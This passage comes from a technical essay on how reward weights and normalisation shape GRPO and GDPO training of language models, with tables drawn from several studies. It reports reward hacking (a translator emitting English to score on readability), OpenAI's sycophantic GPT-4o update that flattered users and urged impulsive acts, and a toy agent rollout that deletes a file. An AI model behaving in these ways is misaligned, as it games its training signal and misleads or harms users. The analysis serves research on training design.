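| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Efficiency | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.065 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Efficiency has a larger weight than format but less influence, because the efficiency scores are closer together. If rollout D had not deleted the file, every rollout would have scored 0 on safety, and the safety term would have had no influence at any weight.

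Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, simulated two independent reward terms with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. When terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the advantage is its weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. The correlations are therefore 0.20 for the first term and 0.98 for the second, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the second. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, also notes that terms can carry substantial weights and still have little effect.

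Ichihara and colleagues also found the problem in real training. They trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with a reward that was the plain sum of an accuracy term and a readability term. They plotted the spread of scores for one run, and readability consistently varied more than accuracy. A Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it wrote a simplified English sentence with no Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model picked its translations over the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. The other two models also lost a little accuracy, but the judge still picked their output over the original models' more often than not.

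A reward term can also gain influence by being noisy. In another experiment, an agent chose among 50 options and its reward had three terms. For each option, the first and third terms had the same average score, but their random noise had standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 respectively. The second term's noise level was in between, and its scores partly conflicted with the first term's. GRPO learned the two less noisy terms slowly or not at all, even though the least noisy one was by far the best guide to which option was good. An erratic judge model could gain influence over an agent's training in the same way.

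### Correlation between terms

Realised influence treats each term on its own. When terms are correlated, they can reinforce or cancel each other in the total, whose variance is

$$s^2 = \sum_k u_k^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} u_j u_k \rho_{jk}$$

where $u_k$ is the realised influence of term $k$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between two terms. In the four-rollout example, the squared influences add up to 0.327, but the variance of the totals is only 0.165. The terms cancel about half of each other's variation.

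Cancellation has two effects. Hu and colleagues describe the first, which applies to the whole group. When reward terms oppose each other, their totals vary less. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those totals, so every advantage gets larger. Here the advantages are about 40% larger than they would be for the same totals if the terms were uncorrelated. Positive correlation makes them smaller. The exchange rates between terms stay the same in both cases, because GRPO uses the same divisor for every rollout in the group.

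The second effect differs from term to term. A formula from Ichihara and colleagues gives each term's correlation with the advantage:

$$\text{corr}_k = \frac{u_k^2 + X_k}{s\,u_k}$$

Here $X_k$ is the sum of the weighted term's covariances with all the other weighted terms. The results for the example are 0.84 for accuracy, 0.12 for safety, −0.22 for format and −0.37 for efficiency. Format and efficiency have negative results even though their weights are positive. On balance, this group of rollouts pushes the model slightly toward bad formatting and more tool calls, because the only badly formatted rollout (B) was correct and the only incorrect one (C) was well formatted and efficient.

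Four rollouts are a tiny sample, and other groups may have the opposite effect. But some correlations come from the task and persist across groups. In the research question from the previous section, only the rollouts that made four or five searches were right. With accuracy weighted at 1.0, the efficiency weight would have to rise from 0.3 to above 3 before that group favoured fewer searches. On the easier version, where the quick rollouts were right, training would favour fewer searches even if efficiency had a weight of zero.

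### Influence changes as terms saturate

A reward term that returns only 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of rollouts that pass. This peaks at 0.5 when half of them pass and falls to 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. The influence of a format term with a weight of 0.2, measured as weight times standard deviation, therefore falls from 0.10 when half the rollouts are well formatted to 0.02 when 99% are. The other terms then account for more of the advantage, even though the weights haven't changed.

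The same weights can even rank two terms differently for different models. Hu and colleagues used their seven-term reward on models of several sizes, and they report how many of the 228 test problems each model could handle before training. Applying the formula to those rates gives a rough idea of the influence of two of the terms:

| Model | Programs that ran | Influence of running (weight 0.25) | Programs that passed every test | Influence of passing (weight 0.60) |
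|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 61.4% | 0.12 | 1.75% | 0.08 |
| 7 billion parameters | 80.7% | 0.10 | 14.9% | 0.21 |

These rates pool easy and hard problems, so they overstate the variation among rollouts for a single problem. For the small model, running without an error matters more than passing the tests, even though its weight is less than half as large. For the larger model, passing matters about twice as much as running.

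After training with GRPO, the small model wrote 200 programs that ran, up from 140, but only 7 that passed, up from 4. This fits the estimate. The larger model's results don't fit as well, because it gained 11 programs that ran and only 2 that passed, even though passing had the larger influence. Influence measures how hard an update pushes on a term, so a term with more influence can still improve less if it is harder to improve.

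Saturation also happens within a single run. Abdelaziz and colleagues gave equal weights to the validity of the agent's calls and its coverage of the required steps. In three of their four models, validity made most of its gains by step 150 of 350, while coverage improved the most over the run. The averages alone don't show whether the validity scores also bunched together within groups. If they did, the two terms no longer had equal influence in the second half of training. Some developers respond to saturation by adjusting the weights during the run.

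### NVIDIA's length-weight sweep

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether a smaller weight on an easy term makes a model concentrate on a harder one. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition mathematics for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. One term checked the answer, and the other was their 4,000-token limit. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four length weights. These are the GRPO results on AIME, the hardest of their five test sets for this model before training except for one, and on MATH, the easiest:

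| Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | MATH accuracy | MATH responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 94.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 94.0% | 0.5% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long responses. Cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect only on AIME, where the share was 4.9%, compared with 85.6% before training. A quarter of the weight therefore still produced about 97% of the reduction achieved with the full weight.

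Liu and colleagues attribute this to one reward being easier to earn than the other. A model can shorten its responses on almost any problem, but it can't simply start solving problems that are beyond it. Training therefore maximises the easier reward first, largely regardless of its weight. Lowering that weight has little effect until it is small enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

With a length weight of 1.0, the share of AIME responses within the limit rose by 83.5 percentage points and accuracy fell by 5.2 points. At that rate, shortening responses increases the combined reward whenever the length weight is above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06. All four weights are well above this threshold, so they all favour short responses. The threshold is an average, though, and the last few long responses probably come from problems where shortening reduces accuracy more, which may be why the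 effect starts to show at a weight of 0.25.

Normalisation may contribute too. When the model gets a problem right in all 16 rollouts, only length varies, so normalisation produces the same advantages under all four weights. This effect can't be the whole cause, because the sweep had a similar result under GDPO, NVIDIA's variant that normalises each term before applying the weights, where the AIME shares were 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9%.

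AIME accuracy under GRPO did rise by about a point with each cut in the weight. This could be chance, because AIME has only 30 questions a year, and with 16 attempts at each, a point is about five attempts. Changing the rule had a larger effect than changing the weight. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, 29.2% of AIME responses went over the limit at a weight of 1.0.

### Six reward configurations for process models

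The NVIDIA sweep lowered the weight of an easy term. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, instead raised the weight of the quality they wanted. Their models read a description of a business process and wrote a process model, a flowchart in a standard notation, without using any tools. Automatic metrics scored each flowchart from 0 to 1 on syntactic quality (whether it follows the notation's rules), pragmatic quality (whether it is simple enough to understand) and semantic quality (whether it matches a reference flowchart).

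Rombach and colleagues compared six rewards. Two used equal weights and were mathematically identical, but ran on separately written code. A third also used equal weights but scored invalid output 0 instead of −1. The other three each gave one quality a weight of 3/5 and the rest 1/5 each. They applied these rewards to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, starting either from the ordinary model or from one that had first learned to imitate example flowcharts. Testing each with and without a grammar that constrained the output made 48 configurations. They trained the models with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO that computes advantages in the same way, here from groups of four outputs.

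These are the scores on 105 held-out descriptions for models that started from the imitation stage, without the grammar. Each cell gives syntactic / pragmatic / semantic quality, then the number of valid outputs, since only valid outputs received scores.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.824 / 0.794 / 0.561 (36) | 0.869 / 0.807 / 0.595 (78) |
| Equal, first version | 0.869 / 0.923 / 0.592 (101) | 0.876 / 0.922 / 0.584 (101) |
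| Equal, second version | 0.926 / 0.934 / 0.594 (102) | 0.888 / 0.923 / 0.567 (101) |
| Equal, no penalty for invalid output | 0.917 / 0.931 / 0.594 (99) | 0.750 / 0.964 / 0.547 (104) |
| Syntactic emphasis | 0.662 / 0.884 / 0.551 (82) | 0.881 / 0.930 / 0.585 (99) |
| Pragmatic emphasis | 0.871 / 0.813 / 0.593 (82) | 0.812 / 0.946 / 0.592 (102) |
| Semantic emphasis | 0.801 / 0.822 / 0.564 (38) | 0.816 / 0.962 / 0.548 (92) |

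Emphasising any of the three qualities made Llama score worse on that quality than it did under the second equal-weight reward. The syntactic score fell the most, from 0.926 to 0.662. For Qwen, only the pragmatic emphasis had its intended effect, and it came with a lower syntactic score.

Rombach and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the three qualities are all properties of the same flowchart, so pursuing one can damage the structure that the others need. The second is that the advantages become noisy if rollouts barely differ on the emphasised quality. The second is harder to accept, because a term that barely varies has little influence even at triple weight, and the other two terms would still rank the rollouts.

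The penalty for invalid output also limits the effect of these weights. In a hypothetical group of three valid flowcharts with total rewards of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and one invalid flowchart at −1, the advantages are 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and −1.50, so nearly all the variation comes from validity. Before reinforcement learning, Llama produced valid output for only 36 of 105 descriptions. If it did about as badly on the training descriptions, almost every early group contained an invalid rollout, and the choice between 1:1:1 and 3:1:1 had little effect in those groups.

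Scoring invalid output as 0 instead of −1 changes its advantage in this example only from −1.50 to −1.49. That may be why the size of the penalty made no significant difference to Llama. Rombach and colleagues say that Llama rarely produced invalid output after the imitation stage, which doesn't fit the figure of 36 out of 105. But without the penalty, Qwen settled on nearly the same simple flowchart for every description. Normalisation doesn't obviously explain this, although removing the penalty roughly doubles the gaps between valid rollouts.

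The study's case for equal weights as the default is weaker than it looks. The two identical equal-weight rewards gave Llama syntactic scores of 0.869 and 0.926, so repeating the training can shift a score by almost 0.06. The paper's significance tests don't account for this variation, because they compare the outputs of one trained model with those of another. Llama's two largest losses on an emphasised quality, 0.264 and 0.120, are well beyond that range, but most of Qwen's differences are not. The result also depends on the starting point. When Llama started without the imitation stage, the semantic emphasis beat the second equal-weight reward on all three qualities (0.867 / 0.935 / 0.588 against 0.664 / 0.885 / 0.546). The study does give good evidence that tripling the weight on a quality doesn't reliably improve that quality.

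### How developers choose weights

Published recipes usually explain their weights briefly, if at all. Rombach and colleagues chose 3:1:1 because they expected 2:1:1 to make too little difference and 5:1:1 to come close to training on a single quality. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a model trained for both safety and general ability, adds four reward terms. Their weights are set to "comparable scales" so that no term dominates, but the description of the reward doesn't give the values.

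Abdelaziz and colleagues kept the weights for efficiency, tool names and argument values below those for validity and coverage to avoid suppressing exploration early in training. They added the tool-name term after pilot runs in which the calls became valid long before the model reliably picked the right tools. They set the argument-value weight to 0.1 because much higher and much lower weights did not bring similar gains.

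All of these are reasonable starting points, but only the 0.1 comes with a report that other values did worse. None of the three sets of weights is justified by how much each term varied within a group. The aim in *SafeWork-R1* comes closest, but terms on comparable scales can still differ greatly in influence if nearly every rollout passes one and half fail another. A developer can estimate each term's influence with little compute by scoring a few hundred rollouts from the untrained model and multiplying the term's typical standard deviation within a group by its planned weight. The estimates will go out of date as training proceeds, but this check would catch a term that has almost no influence from the start.

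### Adding a term dilutes the others

GRPO scales the advantages in every group to the same overall size, so any influence a new reward term gains reduces the influence of the others. With four uncorrelated terms of equal influence, each has a correlation of 0.50 with the advantage. Adding a fifth such term lowers each correlation to 0.45, even though the first four weights stay the same.

A new term that conflicts with an old one can do far more damage. Suppose the developer in the four-rollout example adds a user rating with a weight of 1.0, and the user likes only C, which was wrong but agreeable. Accuracy and rating now add up to 1 for every rollout, so accuracy no longer affects the advantages, even though its weight is still 1.0. C's advantage rises from −1.27 to +0.88, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

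Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

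OpenAI doesn't mention lowering the primary signal's weight, and a new signal could dilute the primary one without that change. But OpenAI published neither the weights nor the training algorithm, and it called its account an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The case is good evidence that a new reward signal can weaken an existing safeguard, but much weaker evidence of how large the ratings' effect was.

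The usual tests did not reveal the problem either. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

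## Adding the terms before or after normalising them

GRPO adds the weighted terms first and normalises the total afterwards, so a term with widely spread scores has more influence on the advantage than its weight alone would give it. One fix is to normalise each term before adding, so that every term has the same spread. Ichihara and colleagues did this in September 2025 with MO-GRPO, and Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA did it a few months later with GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization).

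### The two procedures

For rollout $i$, GRPO computes one total and compares it with the other totals in the group:

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k r_{k,i}, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GDPO normalises each term over the group, then applies the weights and adds:

$$z_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k z_{k,i}$$

It then normalises these sums over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many tasks:

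$$A_i^{\text{GDPO}} = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

The sums in each group already average zero, so in practice this last step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds terms, and Liu and colleagues found that some runs without it failed to converge. MO-GRPO has no batch step and no weights. Ichihara and colleagues note that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and leave weights to future work.

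GDPO gives every term that varies within a group a standard deviation of 1, so the term's realised influence equals its weight. In the four-rollout example, accuracy had 7.7 times as much influence as efficiency under GRPO, but under GDPO it has 3.3 times as much, which is the ratio of their weights. The scale of the scoring program also no longer affects a term's influence, so ToolRL's correctness score counts the same whether it runs from −3 to 3 or from 0 to 1.

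With the batch-wide divisor, a term's weight also has an effect in groups where only that term varies. If only efficiency varies, a smaller efficiency weight produces smaller advantages under GDPO, whereas GRPO rescales the group's advantages to the same scale whatever the weight.

In TRL, one setting switches between the two procedures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows it as "normalize_then_sum", which applies the weights after normalising.

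### Different scores with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with an example of a group of two rollouts, each scored on two pass-or-fail terms of equal weight, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table extends their example with a third method, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and a last row in which each rollout passes a different term.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO, before the batch step |
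|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 1, on different terms | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues argue that a rollout that beats its rival on both terms should be reinforced more strongly than one that beats it on only one. GDPO does this, unlike GRPO. But GRPO already reinforces the better rollout in both cases, so GDPO changes only how much the group counts relative to others in the batch. Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also makes the update twice as strong for a rollout that wins on both terms.

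Liu and colleagues reply that, with more rollouts or more reward terms, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation produces only slightly more distinct advantage values than standard GRPO, while GDPO produces many more. The number of distinct values is a weak measure of quality, because adding random noise to the scores would also increase it.

The usual description of GDPO is wrong about the last row. In the lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues say that GRPO can give identical scores to an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one. GDPO also gives them identical scores if they are the only two rollouts and the terms have equal weights.

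A three-rollout example in the paper has the same problem. The scores are $r_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 0, 1)$, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. The paper says that GDPO "would yield non-zero advantages", but with equal weights the normalised terms, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), sum to zero for every rollout. Unequal weights would give GDPO non-zero advantages, but they would also make the totals unequal, so GRPO's advantages would be non-zero too.

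GDPO gives different advantages to rollouts with equal totals only when the terms have different spreads within the group. Suppose one rollout passes only the first term, two pass only the second, and one passes neither. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. GDPO's sums of the normalised terms are 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.37. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding first gives many combinations of scores the same advantage, and that normalising first generally does not.

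The extra distinction isn't necessarily useful. GDPO ranks the first rollout higher because fewer rollouts passed the term that it passed, but a rarer success isn't always more important. A developer who gives the raw scores equal weights has chosen to treat the two rollouts as tied.

### Rare passes and rare failures

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out what GDPO is really maximising. If the standard deviations are treated as constants, GDPO gives term $k$ an effective weight on its raw score of

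$$\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the term's standard deviation among the rollouts for task $x$. The less a term varies on a task, the more each point of it counts there. With four rollouts, a pass-or-fail term has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it varies at all, so little changes. Larger groups leave much more room.

If one rollout in sixteen fails the format check, the format scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The failure gets a normalised score of −3.75 and each of the others gets 0.25. If half the rollouts have the right answer, their normalised accuracy score is 0.97 and the others' is −0.97. With equal weights, a right answer that fails the format check totals −2.78, below the −0.72 of a wrong answer that passes. GRPO would give the two equal scores because it adds the rewards before normalising them. In a group of 64, a single format failure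 would get a normalised score of about −7.9.

This amplification is desirable for some terms. With a safety weight of 0.5, a single deletion among those sixteen rollouts lowers a rollout's score slightly more than a right answer raises it, whereas under GRPO it lowers the score only half as much as a right answer raises it. The amplification disappears as the behaviour spreads. If eight of the sixteen rollouts delete files, a deletion again lowers the score half as much as a right answer raises it. Rare successes are amplified in the same way, so the only right answer to a hard problem scores 3.75 on accuracy.

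Continuous terms are riskier because their spread can become tiny without reaching zero. He et al. construct a group in which the first term is nearly mastered and varies by only 0.05 in either direction. Normalising turns those differences into ±1.41, while a genuine success on the second term becomes 1.73. The rollout with that success then ranks below one that failed on the second term but scored slightly higher on the first by luck.

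GRPO has a version of this problem in groups where only length varies. *Learning When to Think* (2026) warns that when the reward shrinks slightly with each token of reasoning, the full-size advantages in such groups divert training from harder problems. The paper subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. GDPO keeps the division, but a developer who scores length as a separate term can at least give it a small weight.

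### The four rollouts again

These are the normalised scores for the example with the deleted file, using the same weights as before (1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5). The second-to-last column shows the sums divided by their standard deviation, as if this group were the entire batch, to make the results comparable with GRPO.

| Rollout | Accuracy | Format | Efficiency | Safety | Weighted sum | GDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
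|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.39 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| C | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.5 | −0.87 | −1.14 | −1.27 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |

The ranking stays the same, and the advantage of D, which deleted the file, barely changes. B loses nearly all of its advantage because its six tool calls now count for more. Under GRPO, a right answer offset the penalty for about 33 calls, and an unsafe act was penalised as heavily as 17 calls. In this group, GDPO reduces those figures to about 14 and 7. They would be different in a group where the number of calls varied more widely.

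GRPO keeps the exchange rate between terms constant, while their influence varies from group to group. GDPO instead keeps their influence constant, apart from the effects of correlation. Its exchange rate therefore varies, so a developer who has worked out that a deleted file should count at least as much as 100 tool calls can't express that in GDPO's weights.

### NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment

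Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the ToolRL task for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. They repeated the training five times and tested the models on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Multi-turn accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
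| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 2.0% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 2.5% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 1.4% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 3.1% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 4.6% | 82.2% |

GDPO does best on every measure, but the gains are modest, and all of these models fail almost every multi-turn task, the kind most like an agent's work. GDPO runs also varied more in how long they took to learn the format.

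GDPO changes the order of operations and also removes the six-to-one difference in scale between correctness and format. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would have helped to separate the two effects.

Leaving out the division stopped the model from learning the format at all. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the change can make training unstable, but the difference in scale offers a more specific explanation. When four rollouts are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO still gives them full-size advantages. Without the division, no advantage in such a group can exceed 0.75, while a group that differs in correctness can produce advantages of up to 4.5. Format therefore has little effect on the update. The correctness score rose about as high as it did under GDPO, which fits this explanation better than general instability.

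### Mathematics and code

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained three models with the same set-up as in their length-weight sweep, giving equal weights to correctness and the 4,000-token limit. The AIME results were:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
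| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beats GRPO for all three models, but all three are less accurate on AIME than they were before training. Training with GDPO still sacrifices accuracy on hard problems for shorter answers, though less than GRPO does. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 57.7%, higher than before training.

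Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO". Across five test sets and three models, GDPO does better on length in all 15 comparisons. On accuracy, it is ahead in ten, level in one and behind in four. They report averages over five training runs for tool calling but not for mathematics, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

GDPO amplifies rare failures, which would explain why the length result is so consistent. Once almost every response is within the limit, a response that exceeds it is often the only one in its group of 16 to do so, and GDPO gives it a length score of −3.75. In the training curves for the smallest model, the longest response in each batch keeps getting shorter under GDPO. Under GRPO, it starts to grow sharply after about 400 steps, while correctness declines.

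The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B and up to three reward terms: the share of tests passed, a length reward for programs that passed every test, and a reward for running without errors. With the first two terms, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, with little change in length. With all three, the two methods had almost the same pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer long responses and fewer programs with errors.

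| Test set | GRPO, two terms | GRPO, three terms | GDPO, two terms | GDPO, three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 45.1% | 44.4% | 48.4% | 45.1% |

Adding the third term lowered the pass rate on every test set under GDPO but raised it on three of the four under GRPO. The drop under GDPO looks like dilution, since each new term in an equally weighted GDPO sum gets as much influence as the pass rate.

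### Comparisons by other researchers

Two other teams compared the methods directly. He et al. reran the tool-calling task, testing on version 4 of the leaderboard, and trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Hu et al. used their seven-term coding reward and averaged the share of problems solved across four test sets.

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
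| Tool calling, 3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Summaries, 1.5B (score out of 20) | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Code, 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| Code, 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Code, 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Code, 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO clearly leads on summaries and with the largest coding model, but it loses to GRPO on tool calling at 3 billion parameters, where NVIDIA had found a gain. The other coding results are practically ties. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. Outside language models, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO worked better than GRPO for an image generator with two reward terms that behave differently, a preference score and a pass-or-fail checklist.

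The evidence for per-term normalisation is strongest where GRPO fails badly. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, a judge model compared each trained model's output with the original model's. MO-GRPO's output won 68% to 89% of comparisons across five combinations of model and language, and it beat GRPO in all five. GRPO without the division beat ordinary GRPO in four of the five, so the division isn't always as necessary as it was in NVIDIA's tool-calling test.

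The starkest case was a Llama model trained to translate English into Chinese, with one reward term for accuracy and another for readability. After GRPO, 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried two simpler fixes. The first added a large penalty to the readability term for output in the wrong language. This cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese output to 1.2%, and the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. The second, tested on Japanese, estimated each term's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used those fixed values throughout training. This also prevented reward hacking, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. Dividing a term by a constant is the same as changing its weight, so a plain weighted sum with well-chosen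 weights gave most of the benefit. But the statistics differ between datasets, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that using the wrong ones makes learning unstable.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested MO-GRPO with a quality score that favours long answers and a length score that opposes it. Training barely changed either score for a Qwen model, with quality going from 5.55 to 5.51 and length from 0.42 to 0.44. They count this as a success because neither objective suffered, but the same thing happens when two terms with equal influence cancel each other and the model learns very little.

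### Verma's runs on a search agent

The main contrary evidence comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs. Verma trained a search agent with five reward terms: answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. The most successful version, v5, made the behaviour terms depend on accuracy through a gate and used a single sum as the reward.

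Verma then tried normalising each term separately. The book also calls this "GDPO", here short for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and says it is a different method from NVIDIA's. But the central step in both is to normalise each term within the group and then combine the terms.

| Run | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five terms, each normalised | Failed |
| G2 | Terms for search strategy | Crashed or unstable |
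| G3 | Strategy terms with a gate | Out of memory near step 213, no learning |
| G4 | "Budgeted marginal utility" | Stopped near step 250, no learning |

None of the four beat v5. Verma blames correlated terms and a diluted correctness signal. In a search agent, accuracy, grounding and cost tend to rise together, so improving one term can worsen another, and their effects on training partly cancel.

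Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because opposing terms also cancel in an ordinary sum. What normalising changes is how large the opposing term is. The earlier research question, where only the slower rollouts were right, gives an example. These are the advantages under GRPO and the GDPO sums before the batch step:

| Rollout | Answer | Searches | GRPO, equal weights | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, efficiency weight 0.3 |
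|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Wrong | 1 | −0.73 | 0.23 | −0.54 |
| F | Wrong | 2 | −0.98 | −0.32 | −0.70 |
| G | Right | 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| H | Right | 5 | 0.73 | −0.23 | 0.54 |

With equal weights, GDPO makes a wrong answer after one search more likely and a right answer after five searches less likely, which is the failure Verma describes. Giving efficiency a weight of 0.3 after normalising removes this failure, so the failure is an argument against equal weights more than against normalising first. Verma's setup allowed a weight for each term, but the book doesn't present any of the four runs as a test of different weights.

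The runs are also less conclusive than the "clean negative" Verma calls them. One crashed and another ran out of memory, and the results table has no best score for G1 or G2. Verma followed v5 to step 750, three times as far as the longest per-term run with a stated stopping point. The book's description of the method has no batch step, and NVIDIA found that some runs fail without one. However, Verma limits the conclusion to this kind of task and accepts that the method may work where terms are uncorrelated.

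Another search agent shows that per-term normalisation can work even with related terms and a gate. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, used NVIDIA's GDPO to train MultiSearch, an agent that sends several queries at once and merges the results. Its reward had an answer term, a bonus for using multiple queries and a bonus for merged notes that contained the correct answer. A gate withheld both bonuses unless the rollout's answer was at least partly right. MultiSearch had the best average score among the methods compared on seven question-answering tests. The comparison doesn't show how much GDPO contributed, because the other agents also searched differently.

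If correlation were the main problem, removing it should help. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) finds substantial correlations between terms under GDPO in coding, writing and mathematics. It removes much of this correlation by whitening, which turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones. Olaleye and colleagues tested a similar method on tool calling. With three terms, it reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, by 3.8% on average, but its accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower. Their method also normalised over the batch instead of the group, so whitening may not have caused either result.

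Whitening can also make a term's effective weight negative, so that training penalises what the term was meant to reward. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this happens to the lighter term when the correlation between the two exceeds 0.55. Olaleye and colleagues saw this in a mathematics task where accuracy and format were almost perfectly correlated, and training lowered the format score from 0.67 to 0.13.

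## Which compromises a weighted sum can reach

With GRPO or GDPO, a developer chooses a compromise between reward terms by setting their weights. This works only if some set of weights leads to the compromise the developer wants, and whether one exists depends on the outcomes the agent can achieve.

An agent's outcome is its average score on each reward term. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. An agent on the front can improve on one term only by getting worse on another.

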